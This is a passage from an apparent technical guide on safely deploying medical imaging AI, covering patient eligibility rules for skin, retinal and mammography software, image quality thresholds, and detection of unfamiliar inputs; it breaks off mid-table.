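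The dermatologists who checked DERM's proposed discharges overturned 1,317 of 3,344 (39%). The study does not break these down by reason, so it is unclear how many they overturned because the lesion should never have been submitted.

There is little other evidence on consistency. NHS England reports that hub staff in Leicester said they were highly confident in their jobs, but confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. In the same document, NHS England lists failure to apply the exclusion criteria correctly as a risk that services should monitor. One provider audits all its benign cases and checks the patient's identity and the lesion's location against hospital records.

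NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider having a clinician review cases when they first introduce DERM, and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how they are using it. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* adds that this period helps a site understand how staff apply the exclusions. The review is most useful if the reviewer records "should have been excluded" separately from "wrong label". Reviewing only the cases that DERM has cleared would miss ineligible lesions that it labelled suspicious.

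A clinic can also measure how consistently staff apply the criteria by having two of them check the same 200 lesions independently. If each excludes a quarter of the lesions, which is roughly the rate in NHS use, they would agree on about 125 by chance. If they agree on 180, their raw agreement is 90%, but they have agreed on only 55 of the 75 lesions beyond chance, or 73%. This second percentage is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. The 20 lesions on which they disagree are more useful than either percentage because they show which criteria need clearer wording.

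### When a field is optional

Thomas and colleagues also show that optional questions can often go unanswered. Staff did not have to record a patient's Fitzpatrick skin type, and it was missing for 3,807 of 7,220 lesions (53%) in Birmingham, compared with 1 of 1,351 in West Suffolk.

Skin type did not decide eligibility then, but it now affects who needs a human review. Skin Analytics offers a rule on its platform that automatically sends patients with types V and VI to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. With records like Birmingham's, the rule could have applied to only the 88 lesions that staff had recorded as type V or VI. If those types were equally common among lesions with no recorded skin type, the rule would have missed about 98 more. Treating every lesion with a missing skin type as type V or VI would have included them all, but it would have made more than half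 of Birmingham's lesions subject to review. Making the skin type field compulsory is a better remedy, and it seems feasible given West Suffolk's nearly complete records.

### A patient with three moles

Some criteria exclude a patient entirely, while others exclude only certain lesions. A 17-year-old cannot use DERM for any mole. A man with moles on his shoulder, back and the sole of his foot can use it for all but the one on his foot.

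The local limit on the number of lesions determines whether he gets that far. NHS England's summary of the criteria allows patients with one to three suspicious lesions, but a footnote in the same document lists "more than two" as a reason not to assess a patient. With three lesions, he is eligible under the summary but excluded by the footnote.

If staff submit the two eligible moles, DERM assesses each separately. Both results may be "benign", and a clinic can set the software to add "Discharge and give safety netting advice" to each. Neither result covers the third mole. If the clinic's system sends a discharge letter whenever all the results are benign, the man will read that he has nothing to worry about, although nobody has assessed his foot.

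The system should compare the number of benign results with the number of lesions on the referral, not the number submitted. If a patient is referred with three moles and the one on the sole is excluded, two benign results for two submitted lesions would look complete, even though the third mole was never submitted. Staff therefore have to enter all three moles in the record before they photograph any of them, and mark the one on the sole as excluded.

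DERM also gives a separate result for each lesion it finds in a dermoscopic image. If the close-up of the man's shoulder includes a harmless freckle beside the mole, DERM may return three benign results for two submitted moles. A system that only counts results would then match them with the three moles on the referral and discharge him. The system therefore has to link each result to a particular lesion.

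According to Skin Analytics, the clinic is responsible for the wording of the letter. A safe version would name the body sites: "The moles on your left shoulder and lower back look harmless. We have not yet assessed the mole on your right foot. A dermatologist will look at it, and we will contact you by 14 May." The letter should not include the phrase "your skin check was clear" while any lesion is awaiting assessment.

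The Birmingham and West Suffolk rule avoids a partial letter by keeping the patient on the urgent pathway for all their lesions. This is simpler and safer, and a dermatologist sees all the moles together, but it reduces the saving. If each lesion had an independent 25% chance of exclusion, 25% of patients with one lesion would stay with the dermatologist, against 44% of those with two and 58% of those with three. Lesions on the same person are not independent, so the true increase is probably smaller.

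In the Oslo pilot study of EyeArt, one participant had had laser treatment in one eye, and the researchers excluded only that eye. A clinic could not easily do the same. EyeArt needs images of both eyes, so excluding one eye means excluding the patient.

### Checking the record automatically in radiology

Radiology departments can automate more of the eligibility check because each image comes with structured data. Hospitals store and send medical images in a standard format called DICOM, and every DICOM file has a header made up of labelled fields. The fields that matter for eligibility include the patient's date of birth or age, the body part, the side of the body, the view (the direction from which the machine took the image), the machine's make and model, and whether a breast implant is present.

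A routing program reads these fields in each new examination and sends the examination to the AI device if its rules allow, or to the normal list for human readers if they don't. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that publishes specifications for connecting hospital systems, has a profile called AI Workflow for Imaging, which covers how systems request an analysis and follow its progress. The hospital and the manufacturer still have to decide which patients to exclude.

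The rules depend on the accuracy of the fields, which come from different sources. The date of birth usually comes from the appointments system, which staff check against the patient. The machine often fills in the body part and view from the protocol, the set of exposure settings that the radiographer selects. A radiographer who X-rays a wrist with the hand protocol still selected may produce a good picture of a wrist with "hand" in its header. The implant field may depend on someone remembering to set it. Hospitals filled it in inconsistently for the mammography collection that Goldring and colleagues studied, so a rule should not rely on it alone.

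A hospital should measure the error rate in its own headers before it writes any rules. For common fields, such as the view, someone can compare the header with the picture in a few hundred consecutive examinations. That method works badly for implants because, if 2% of women have them, 300 examinations will include only about six. It is more efficient to search old radiology reports for the word "implant", confirm 100 cases by eye, and count how many have the implant tag in the header.

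### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

An eligibility rule can list the values it accepts or the values it rejects. With a permitted list, an examination goes to the software only if the implant field contains "no". With a forbidden list, it goes unless the field contains "yes". Both give the same result when the field is filled in, even if the entry is wrong, but when the field is blank, only the forbidden list lets the examination through.

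| Implant field | Woman has implants? | Permitted list | Forbidden list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Yes | Stops her, correctly | Stops her, correctly |
| "Yes" | No | False reject | False reject |
| "No" | No | Accepts her, correctly | Accepts her, correctly |
| "No" | Yes | False accept | False accept |
| Blank | Yes | Stops her, correctly | False accept |
| Blank | No | False reject | Accepts her, correctly |

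In a hypothetical service that screens 10,000 women, 200 have implants. The implant field is "yes" for 80 of them, "no" for 10, and blank for 110. For the other 9,800 women, it is "no" for 7,000 and blank for 2,800.

The forbidden list stops 80 of the 200 women with implants and lets the other 120 through. The permitted list lets through only the 10 wrongly marked "no" for implants, but it also stops 2,800 women whom the software could have assessed, or 28% of everyone screened. Excluding that many would make the device not worth buying.

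A third option is to have a person check the 2,910 examinations where the field is blank, which would take about eight hours at ten seconds each. A reviewer who made no mistakes would find the 110 women with implants and release the other 2,800, but would still miss the 10 women with a wrong "no". No rule based only on this field can find those 10, so the service needs a second source, such as a question on the form that women fill in before the X-ray.

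For equipment, a list of permitted models is usually better than a list of excluded ones, because nobody can list every unsuitable camera and new models keep appearing. Skin Analytics' list of permitted hardware approves phones and dermoscopes in pairs. A clinic can own a phone and a dermoscope that are both on the list but not approved for use together, so the rule has to check the combination.

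The two kinds of list also fail differently when equipment changes. If a software update alters the way an X-ray machine writes its model name, a permitted list will block every examination from that machine, and staff will probably notice the same morning. If the hospital buys an unsuitable machine, a forbidden list written before the purchase will let its images through without warning.

### Widefield photographs in Oslo

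*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* excluded 25 of its 136 participants (18%) at Oslo University Hospital because of the camera used to photograph their eyes. EyeArt needs two photographs of each eye that cover 45 degrees of the retina, one centred on the macula (the centre of vision) and one on the optic nerve. The 25 participants had been photographed with an Optos widefield camera, which captures far more of the retina at once, and EyeArt could not analyse those images.

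Nothing about the 25 people made them unsuitable. The hospital also had a Zeiss Clarus camera whose images the researchers were able to use, so a check at booking might have sent some or all of them to that camera. If the problem is found only after the photograph, the patient has to make another visit.

The Clarus camera covers 133 degrees, so the researchers cropped its images to about 45 degrees before uploading them. The cropped images had the right shape, but the camera had not yet been validated for use with EyeArt, and the researchers suggest that this could explain the software's low specificity (83.0% for retinopathy that needs referral). They could not test this explanation because they did not photograph the same eyes with a validated camera. The study still shows why a rule should check the camera model as well as the image size, since cropping changes the size but not the optics.

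A rule that only required four photographs would still allow the researchers' other workaround, submitting one eye's images twice. The clinic would then record a result for an eye that the software had never assessed.

### A rule set for a mammography device

Breast screening needs rules for implants, missing views and extra views. The example below is for a device like the Google system, which takes exactly four images and treats them as one case. The four standard views show each breast from above and at an angle from the side. The routing program applies the rules in order.

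| Step | What the program checks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make and model of the X-ray machine | On the manufacturer's list: go to step 2. Anything else, or blank: two human readers |
| 2 | Implant field on every image, any implant-displaced view, and the woman's record from earlier rounds | Any sign of an implant: two human readers. "No" throughout: go to step 3. Blank, with no other sign: a member of staff looks at the images |
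| 3 | Whether each of the four standard views is there | All there, with no extra image: send to the software. A view missing: step 4. All there, with extra images: step 5 |
| 4 | Whether the missing image is still in transit | It arrives after a short wait: return to step 2. It does not: two human readers |
| 5 | Whether the manufacturer allows staff to select images | Yes: a radiographer picks four. No: two human readers |

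The program has to check for implants before it counts the images. If it counted first, it would treat an examination with implant-displaced views as one with extra images and prompt a radiographer to pick four. A radiographer in a hurry might pick the four standard views, and the software would then receive an examination that looked complete.

An implant in one breast excludes the whole examination, because the device returns one classification for all four images. Step 2 uses the earlier record because women usually keep their implants from one round to the next, and a different person may have filled in the field last time. This check will occasionally exclude a woman who has since had her implants removed, until someone corrects the record.

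Step 3 checks for each view by name. A set of four images might contain two of the left breast from above, two angled views, and none of the right breast from above. A program that only counted the images would send this incomplete set to the software.

The wait in step 4 helps distinguish views delayed by a slow network from views that nobody took. A woman who has had a mastectomy will never have four standard views, and her examination should not sit in a queue until someone notices it. The hospital therefore has to set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, after which the examination goes to human readers.

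Step 5 needs a person because the newest image is not always the best one. If the first image was blurred and the radiographer repeated it, the second should go to the software. If the breast was too large for one image, the second may show only the part that the first left out, and a program that always chose the latest image would then miss most of the breast.

Before the device goes live, the hospital can test the rules on old examinations whose correct route it already knows. The test cases should include a woman with implants and a blank field, a woman with one breast, a repeated image, a large breast that needed several images, and an examination from a machine that is not on the list. Staff should repeat the test after any change to the X-ray machines, the routing program or the manufacturer's exclusions, because each can alter a field or value that the rules depend on.

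## Checking image quality automatically

A routing program can read the image headers to confirm that all four standard mammograms have arrived, but the headers don't show whether the woman moved during one of them. Software has to examine the image itself to detect that. An automatic quality check scores each image and rejects it if the score falls below a threshold. Ideally, the person taking the image sees the reason for the rejection immediately and can try again while the patient is still there.

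The score can come from a simple rule or a trained model. A rule might measure average brightness, or how abruptly it changes between neighbouring pixels, since edges soften in a blurred photograph. A model learns from images that people have already sorted. For *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (2021), two ophthalmology fellows labelled photographs from a community screening programme, and their definition of "gradable" required the whole optic disc to be in view. It is easier to explain why an image failed a rule, because each measurement corresponds to one fault. If a model returns only a single score, the photographer may not know whether to adjust the lamp or reposition the patient.

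The check also has to be quick. Skevas, Pérez de Olaguer and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease*, describe a system at a Hamburg eye clinic that returned a quality score about six seconds after each photograph and prompted the nurse to retake any that were "inadequate". The nurse then submitted the images for disease analysis, which took about 46 seconds for two images. If the system had rejected images only after this analysis, some patients would already have left the chair.

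### DERM's three steps

DERM first checks that each image shows skin and is of the expected type, either dermoscopic or ordinary. It then tests whether the image is too dark or too blurred, and analyses the lesion only if enough images pass. The two checks produce different error messages, so the user can tell whether to attach the dermoscope or hold it still. A "System error" message means the connection between the clinic's system and DERM has failed, so retaking the photograph won't help.

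The outcome depends on which images pass and on the pathway the clinic has agreed with Skin Analytics.

| Images submitted | Images that pass | What DERM does |
|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic, plus two or more ordinary | Dermoscopic and at least two ordinary | Can analyse both types together |
| Dermoscopic, plus two or more ordinary | Dermoscopic and fewer than two ordinary | Analyses the dermoscopic image alone |
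| Dermoscopic, plus two or more ordinary | Ordinary only | Stops, with no result |
| Dermoscopic only | Dermoscopic | Analyses it |
| Ordinary only | At least two | Analyses them |

As the third row shows, DERM stops if a dermoscopic image fails, even when it comes with two good ordinary photographs that DERM could analyse by themselves. This is probably because ordinary photographs alone give less accurate results. By the company's own figures, they cause more than twice as many false alarms as dermoscopic images, and the instructions reserve them for patients without access to dermoscopy and for lesions too large for the dermoscope. If DERM switched to the ordinary photographs automatically, a patient could get the less accurate analysis just because the photographer's hand shook, whereas stopping prompts a retake.

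In the second row, DERM gives a result even though some images failed. The "Analysis Modality" field shows which type of image it used, so a clinic that wants the combined analysis for every patient should check that field.

The dermoscopic image of a mole on the ear may never be sharp enough. Ordinary photographs alone can be used when dermoscopy is unavailable or the mole is too large, but neither condition clearly applies here. The clinic should settle how to handle these cases with Skin Analytics when they approve the pathway. Until then, these patients should see a clinician.

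### Rejecting photographs that people can read

Software and human graders can judge image quality differently even in good conditions. A study in Hamburg admitted only people whose eyes were clear enough for a sharp photograph, and a nurse dilated their pupils. Among the 231 patients, the software passed two eyes that a specialist could not grade and rejected 13 eyes, in 12 patients, that the specialist could grade. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

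In a much larger comparison, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined ARDA, Google's retinopathy software, after it had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. They sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites and asked three ophthalmologists to grade it. ARDA classed 947 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists classed 596 (13.1%) that way. ARDA therefore falsely rejected at least 351 photographs, or 9% of those the ophthalmologists could read, and more if it passed any of the 596.

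Brant and colleagues explain that the quality threshold was deliberately strict, to give the disease model better images, and that it could in principle be adjusted for each institution. On photographs the ophthalmologists could grade, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0%, and it still referred the four patients whose disease it had underrated. But the strict threshold led to extra referrals, because anyone with an ungradable eye had to see a specialist. Older people were affected more, since ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% of those from younger people.

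The ophthalmologists also rejected more photographs for macular oedema (822) than for retinopathy (596), so at least 226 photographs were good enough to grade for retinopathy but not for macular oedema. A device that screens for both conditions needs a quality check for each, or a single check strict enough for the condition that is harder to grade.

### Accepting photographs that people cannot read

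Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, found the opposite fault at ten Danish general practices. Their software, RetinaLyze, checks the retina for red spots and returns green for none, yellow for a few, red for more than three and grey for insufficient image quality. It never returned grey, but at least one of two people experienced in judging retinal photographs considered 68 of the same images (18.6%) ungradable. The two agreed on 89.2% of images, so requiring both to reject an image would have given a lower figure.

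The 183 patients also had an examination with dilated pupils at an eye clinic, on average six weeks later. Krogh and colleagues could therefore check the software's results even for photographs that people couldn't read. The software detected retinopathy in 14 of 19 affected eyes (a sensitivity of 73.7%) when those photographs were included, and in 12 of 15 (80.0%) when they were excluded. Specificity barely changed (90.2% and 89.0%). The difference in sensitivity comes from only four eyes, of which the software missed two, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the lenient check did.

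The way the software works is a better reason for concern. If a photograph is too blurred to show any red spots but passes the quality check, the software counts none and returns a green result, as it would for a healthy eye.

Human checks did not reliably make up for this. The practices' staff had learned to judge the photographs, but had also heard that the software would detect poor ones, and a few relied on it. The camera showed each photograph for only two seconds, after which staff had to reopen it to see it again.

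The check in Moga, a district of Punjab, was almost as lenient. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, report that the software rejected 4 of the 50 eyes that humans had judged ungradable, a specificity for gradability of 8%. Of those 50 eyes, 21 (42%) had a cataract, and the software accepted all 21. It would probably have given a result to a man like the one with the cataract in the earlier examples.

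A buyer could overlook this fault, because the software and the graders agreed on 640 of 686 eyes (93%). Agreement was high mainly because most of the photographs were good. A buyer would learn more by asking the supplier what share of ungradable images the software rejects. Before the launch in Moga, a test on 500 eyes had already shown that the same product accepted every one, including 16 that the human grader could not read. The team chose the product because it was the best of three at detecting retinopathy.

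Duggal and colleagues suspect that the cataracts caused false alarms. They report a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy and a specificity of 64.7%. But in their counts, the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so sensitivity cannot have been higher than 66%. The two percentages may have been swapped. If so, the software's main error was missing disease, though the counts don't show whether cataracts contributed.

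### Which error does more harm

In autonomous use, a false accept is usually the more dangerous error because nobody finds out. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years, so a patient who is falsely reassured for a year can lose their sight. After a false reject, the patient and the clinic know there is no result. In assistive use, a clinician who opens the photograph can see that it is hazy and disregard the software's answer.

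A strict check can do more harm than a lenient one if rejected patients don't see a specialist. In an invented example, 1,000 people have borderline photographs and 100 of them have retinopathy. If the check accepts the photographs, the software flags 60 of the 100 and wrongly clears 40. If the check rejects the photographs, the clinic refers all 1,000 people.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
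|---|---|---|
| People with retinopathy who are referred | 60 | 100 |
| Share of them who attend | 80% | 40% |
| People with retinopathy whom a specialist sees | 48 | 40 |

The example assumes that people told they may have a disease attend more often than people told their photograph failed. If both groups attended at the same rate, rejecting the photographs would find more disease but also use many more appointments. That is a serious drawback where specialists are scarce, because a healthy person with a rejected photograph may delay the appointment of someone with retinopathy.

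Attendance after referral can be very poor. In Moga, only 9 of the 64 people referred are known to have gone to an eye specialist. The researchers reached just 28 of them by telephone, so a few more may have gone. Eleven people said they hadn't gone because it was harvest season.

### The Thai clinics

Google had already seen the effects of a strict check in Thailand. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) describes field research with the Ministry of Public Health in clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

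Before they had the software, nurses photographed patients' retinas and emailed the pictures to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks. Answers typically took one to two weeks. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses felt able to recognise retinopathy but not to judge its severity. The software was meant to give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, leaving many patients without a result, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), MIT Technology Review's report on the study. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to refuse any image below a set standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

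Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or with jobs they couldn't easily leave. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the picture. Clinics should forbid editing, because brightening a photograph may get it past the check without restoring detail the camera failed to capture.

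Slow internet connections also delayed screening in several clinics, since the software ran on a remote server and staff had to upload every image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours. A quality check that runs on the camera would avoid part of this delay, because staff would upload only the photographs that passed.

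*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger trial of Google's system, which ran in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred, but that number combines retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight. According to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*, between 8% and 39% of images in the trial were rejected. This range presumably reflects differences between clinics, in which case a national average would be a poor guide for any one of them. Retina specialists also looked at every image during the trial, so they could have caught unreadable photographs that the software had accepted, a safeguard that an autonomous service would lack.

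### What to do after a rejection

The first retake should correct the fault that caused the rejection. If a retinal photograph is dark, the pupil may be too small. In Denmark, staff darkened the room and waited at least 20 seconds between photographs, because the flash makes the pupil shrink. In Moga, patients sat in the dark for at least two minutes before being photographed. If a skin photograph is blurred, the photographer can press the dermoscope more firmly against the skin.

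Retaking a photograph indefinitely is unsafe because each attempt is another chance for an unreadable image to pass the quality check. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 20% of the unreadable photographs of an eye. If the attempts were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 49% after three attempts and 74% after six. In practice, a cataract clouds every photograph in much the same way, so the quality scores will be similar and the true chances will be lower, though they will still rise with each attempt.

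The Indian programme allowed up to three photographs of each eye without drops. If all were ungradable, staff dilated the pupils. The IDx-DR trial used a similar sequence and allowed three more attempts after dilation. A clinic could adopt this rule:

1. Take up to three photographs of each eye, correcting the likely fault each time.
2. If none passes, dilate the pupils, unless the patient has a reason to avoid the drops.
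3. Take up to three more. If none passes, stop and refer the patient.
4. Stop sooner if every photograph has the same haze or the patient is known to have a dense cataract.

Dilating the pupil helps when it is too small, but can't clear a clouded lens. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* recommends referring patients to an eye clinic when a dense cataract blocks the view. Scotland's screening programme examines people with a slit lamp when photography fails.

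Rebooking the patient for more photographs often works, but it is a weaker option because the patient has no gradable result in the meantime. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 72% of people whose first images were ungradable had a gradable result at their next screening.

DERM also needs a local limit on image attempts, because Skin Analytics' troubleshooting advice is to retake and resubmit, and it gives no maximum. Three attempts is a reasonable limit for most moles. For a mole on the ear, staff might stop after two if both images were blurred despite good technique.

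Staff should keep the rejected images and record the reason for each. If one patient's photographs fail repeatedly, the cause is probably that patient's eye or skin. If many patients' photographs fail in the same room, the cause is more likely to be the lighting, the camera or the operator's inexperience. The student at Karlsburg lost many images to inexperience on the first day. In Moga, 74% of images were gradable at first because of uncontrolled lighting and power problems. After the team sealed the windows, adjusted the seating and reinforced the equipment, between 93% and 96% were gradable, depending on which of their figures one uses. A clinic should make improvements like these before it considers a different threshold.

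### Setting the threshold from local images

To choose a threshold, a clinic needs a sample of its own photographs, each with the software's quality score and a human judgement of whether it is gradable. The sample should be consecutive and include the photographs the software rejected, because the clinic cannot count false rejects without them.

Two graders should judge each photograph without seeing its score, and a third should settle disagreements. They need a precise question, such as "Could you rule out retinopathy that needs referral from this photograph?" In Moga, a gradable image had to show at least 80% of the field and the blood vessels clearly up to their third branching. A clinic that used a different definition would get a different threshold from the same photographs.

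The figures below are invented. Graders judged 500 photographs and found 400 gradable and 100 ungradable. The software scores each photograph from 0 to 100 and rejects those below a threshold.

| Threshold | False rejects (of 400) | False accepts (of 100) | All rejected | Ungradable share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 60 | 48 | 13.3% |
| 50 | 24 | 25 | 99 | 6.2% |
| 70 | 60 | 8 | 152 | 2.3% |
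| 85 | 140 | 2 | 238 | 0.8% |

Moving up the table from 30 to 50 prevents 35 false accepts and adds 16 false rejects, which is worthwhile in almost any setting. Moving from 50 to 70 adds about two false rejects for every false accept it prevents, and moving from 70 to 85 adds about 13.

An autonomous service with prompt referrals might choose a threshold of 70. If a clinician looks at every photograph anyway, 50 may be enough. A threshold of 85 would be hard to justify, because the clinic would reject nearly half of its photographs to prevent six more false accepts. If patients with rejected photographs rarely reach a specialist, even 70 may be too strict, and the clinic should improve its referrals before it makes the software autonomous.

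If a check accepts 8 of 100 ungradable photographs, its true false-accept rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The precision of this estimate depends more on the number of ungradable photographs than on the total. If 20% of photographs are ungradable, a clinic needs about 500 photographs to find 100 ungradable ones, but if the share is 7%, as it was in Moga, it needs about 1,400. The clinic should then test its threshold on a fresh set of photographs, since a threshold picked to suit one sample will usually look slightly better on that sample than on later ones.

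Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, because software can sometimes read a photograph that people can't. A stronger test would be to examine the eyes of everyone in the sample with their pupils dilated, as the Danish study did, and measure how much disease the software misses at each quality score. Few clinics will have enough patients with retinopathy to do this alone, so it is reasonable to ask the manufacturer to do it.

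The manufacturer usually controls the threshold as well. Skin Analytics lists the DERM settings that it can change by agreement with a clinic, and the quality check is not among them. The clinic can still use the sample to decide whether the check is good enough for autonomous use. If the check is too lenient, the clinic can require the photographer to open each picture at full size and confirm that the blood vessels are clear before submitting it. This should be a separate step with its own field in the system, because some of the Danish staff skipped it when they thought the software was checking. A sharp photograph of something the software was not trained to assess can still pass both the photographer's check and the software's.

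## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and uncertain results

A check for blur and darkness will pass a sharp photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma, and DERM, which has no label for this rare cancer, will then mislabel it. An image can also be unfamiliar because it contains something that seldom or never appeared in the model's training data. *A Competition, Benchmark, Code, and Data for Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a contest to detect lesions in breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. In one test case, most of the models failed to detect a mass because of a breast implant in the same image.

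### Why the answer can still look confident

A typical classifier calculates a raw score for each of its labels and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw score for label k, and K is the number of labels. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a model with two labels scores a mole 4 for "benign" and 1 for "melanoma". The probability of "benign" is then 95%. A lesion that resembles neither might score −6 and −9. The difference is still 3, so the probability is still 95%. A high probability for "benign" therefore means that it fits much better than "melanoma", even if neither fits well.

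A model can assign a higher probability to its answer on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues trained a model to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Its average probability for the label "grasper" was 79% when it gave that label to familiar images, but 94% when it gave it to images of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had never seen.

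An unfamiliar object in an image can raise the probability a model assigns to its prediction. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained models on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They tested the models on 478 images that contained these objects and on copies with the objects edited out. In some cases the model was highly confident only when the object was present. One explanation is that a ruler can happen to resemble a pattern associated with a particular diagnosis in the training images.

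### Two ways to detect an unfamiliar image

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest method uses the highest predicted probability and flags the image if

max(p_1, …, p_K) < λ

where λ is a threshold, such as 80%. The lesion that scored −6 and −9 would pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this is a flaw in the whole approach: the probability measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels to choose, while the user wants to know whether the image is of a kind the model was trained on.

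The second method measures distance. Before a neural network calculates its scores, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, its internal features. For each label k, the detector stores the average features of the training images, μ_k, and a covariance matrix, Σ_k, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features f, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance:

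D_k² = (f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f − μ_k)

The detector flags the image if the smallest of these distances exceeds a threshold. For example, two unrelated features might have variances of 4 and 1. An image 4 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 16/4, or 4. An image 4 units away on only the second has a squared distance of 16/1, or 16. With a threshold of 9, the detector flags only the second image. This is usually sensible, since familiar images often differ a good deal on the first feature. But the detector can miss an unfamiliar object that changes only features that normally vary a lot.

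### What the detectors missed

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. They measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table shows results for the difficult cases, which are unfamiliar images that are still fairly similar to the training data.

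| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Highest probability | Distance, one layer | Distance, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on tissue slides | Other tumour types, some from dogs | 55.9% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| Gallbladder surgery | Other instruments and operations | 50.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% |
| Brain MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | 53.5% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

On average, using the highest probability to detect unfamiliar images worked little better than guessing. Measuring distance at several layers of the network looks excellent, but Gutbrod and colleagues had to weight the layers using examples of unfamiliar images, and a clinic does not know in advance which kinds it will encounter.

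Even this detector had trouble with one set of tissue slides, which came from the same scanner and hospital as the training data but showed a different type of cell. It separated another set almost perfectly when the species, scanner and hospital had changed as well. It was therefore better at detecting new equipment than new biology, which makes it poorly suited to a clinic that always uses the same approved phone and dermoscope. The unfamiliar input there may be a rare tumour photographed in the usual way.

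The detector also performed poorly on moderate smoke in the surgical videos. The smoke was often away from the instruments, and training a model to name instruments does little to make its features represent smoke.

A detector that works well on everyday photographs may fail on medical images. According to *SABRE* (2026), one detector based on the highest probability had an AUROC of 87.9% on a set of nature photographs and 29.9% on tissue images. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changes in CT scanner settings made predictions of cancer survival notably worse, and that common detectors could also fail under these changes.

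The colour of an unfamiliar object can affect detection as much as its type. For *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,266 skin images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or charts. The AUROC of the distance method was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, than for black ink. Most of the other detectors also did worse when the colour was unlike a lesion's. The researchers recoloured the charts to check that colour itself made the difference.

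The researchers attribute the missed ink to the same weakness as in the two-feature example, which is that colour varies a lot among ordinary images, so the distance formula gives it little weight. Missing the ink matters because accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower on images with black ink and 20 points lower on those with purple. A photographer can see a pen mark at once, so wiping it off is a better safeguard than relying on software to flag it.

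Implants can be just as hard to detect. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, describes a model trained to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays without pacemakers or other support devices. The researchers tested whether X-rays with pacemakers could be detected as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 58.4% using the model's highest predicted probability and 57.1% using Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, the usual place to measure it. Measuring distance at the best layer raised the AUROC to 75.1%, but the researchers could identify that layer only by testing on pacemakers. A different layer was best when they trained the model on X-rays of men and tested it on X-rays of women. A manufacturer that already knows pacemakers are a problem would probably do better to train a separate model to recognise them.

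### Answering only when confident

The highest probability is more useful for a different problem, when the image is familiar but the model cannot easily choose between its labels. In their 2024 study, Anthony and Kamnitsas also measured how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for one of their two networks:

| | Finds unfamiliar images | Finds wrong answers |
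|---|---|---|
| Skin, highest probability | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, distance | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Breast ultrasound, highest probability | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Breast ultrasound, distance | 77.1% | 52.7% |

They recommend using both methods together, which leaves more patients without a result than using either one alone. If each method wrongly rejects 5% of suitable images, and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly reject nearly 10%.

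How much abstention helps depends on the confidence threshold. The table below lists ten invented patients, from the device's most confident result to its least confident. Each row gives the coverage and the error rate if the device answers for that patient and everyone above, and abstains for the rest.

| Patient | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
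| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
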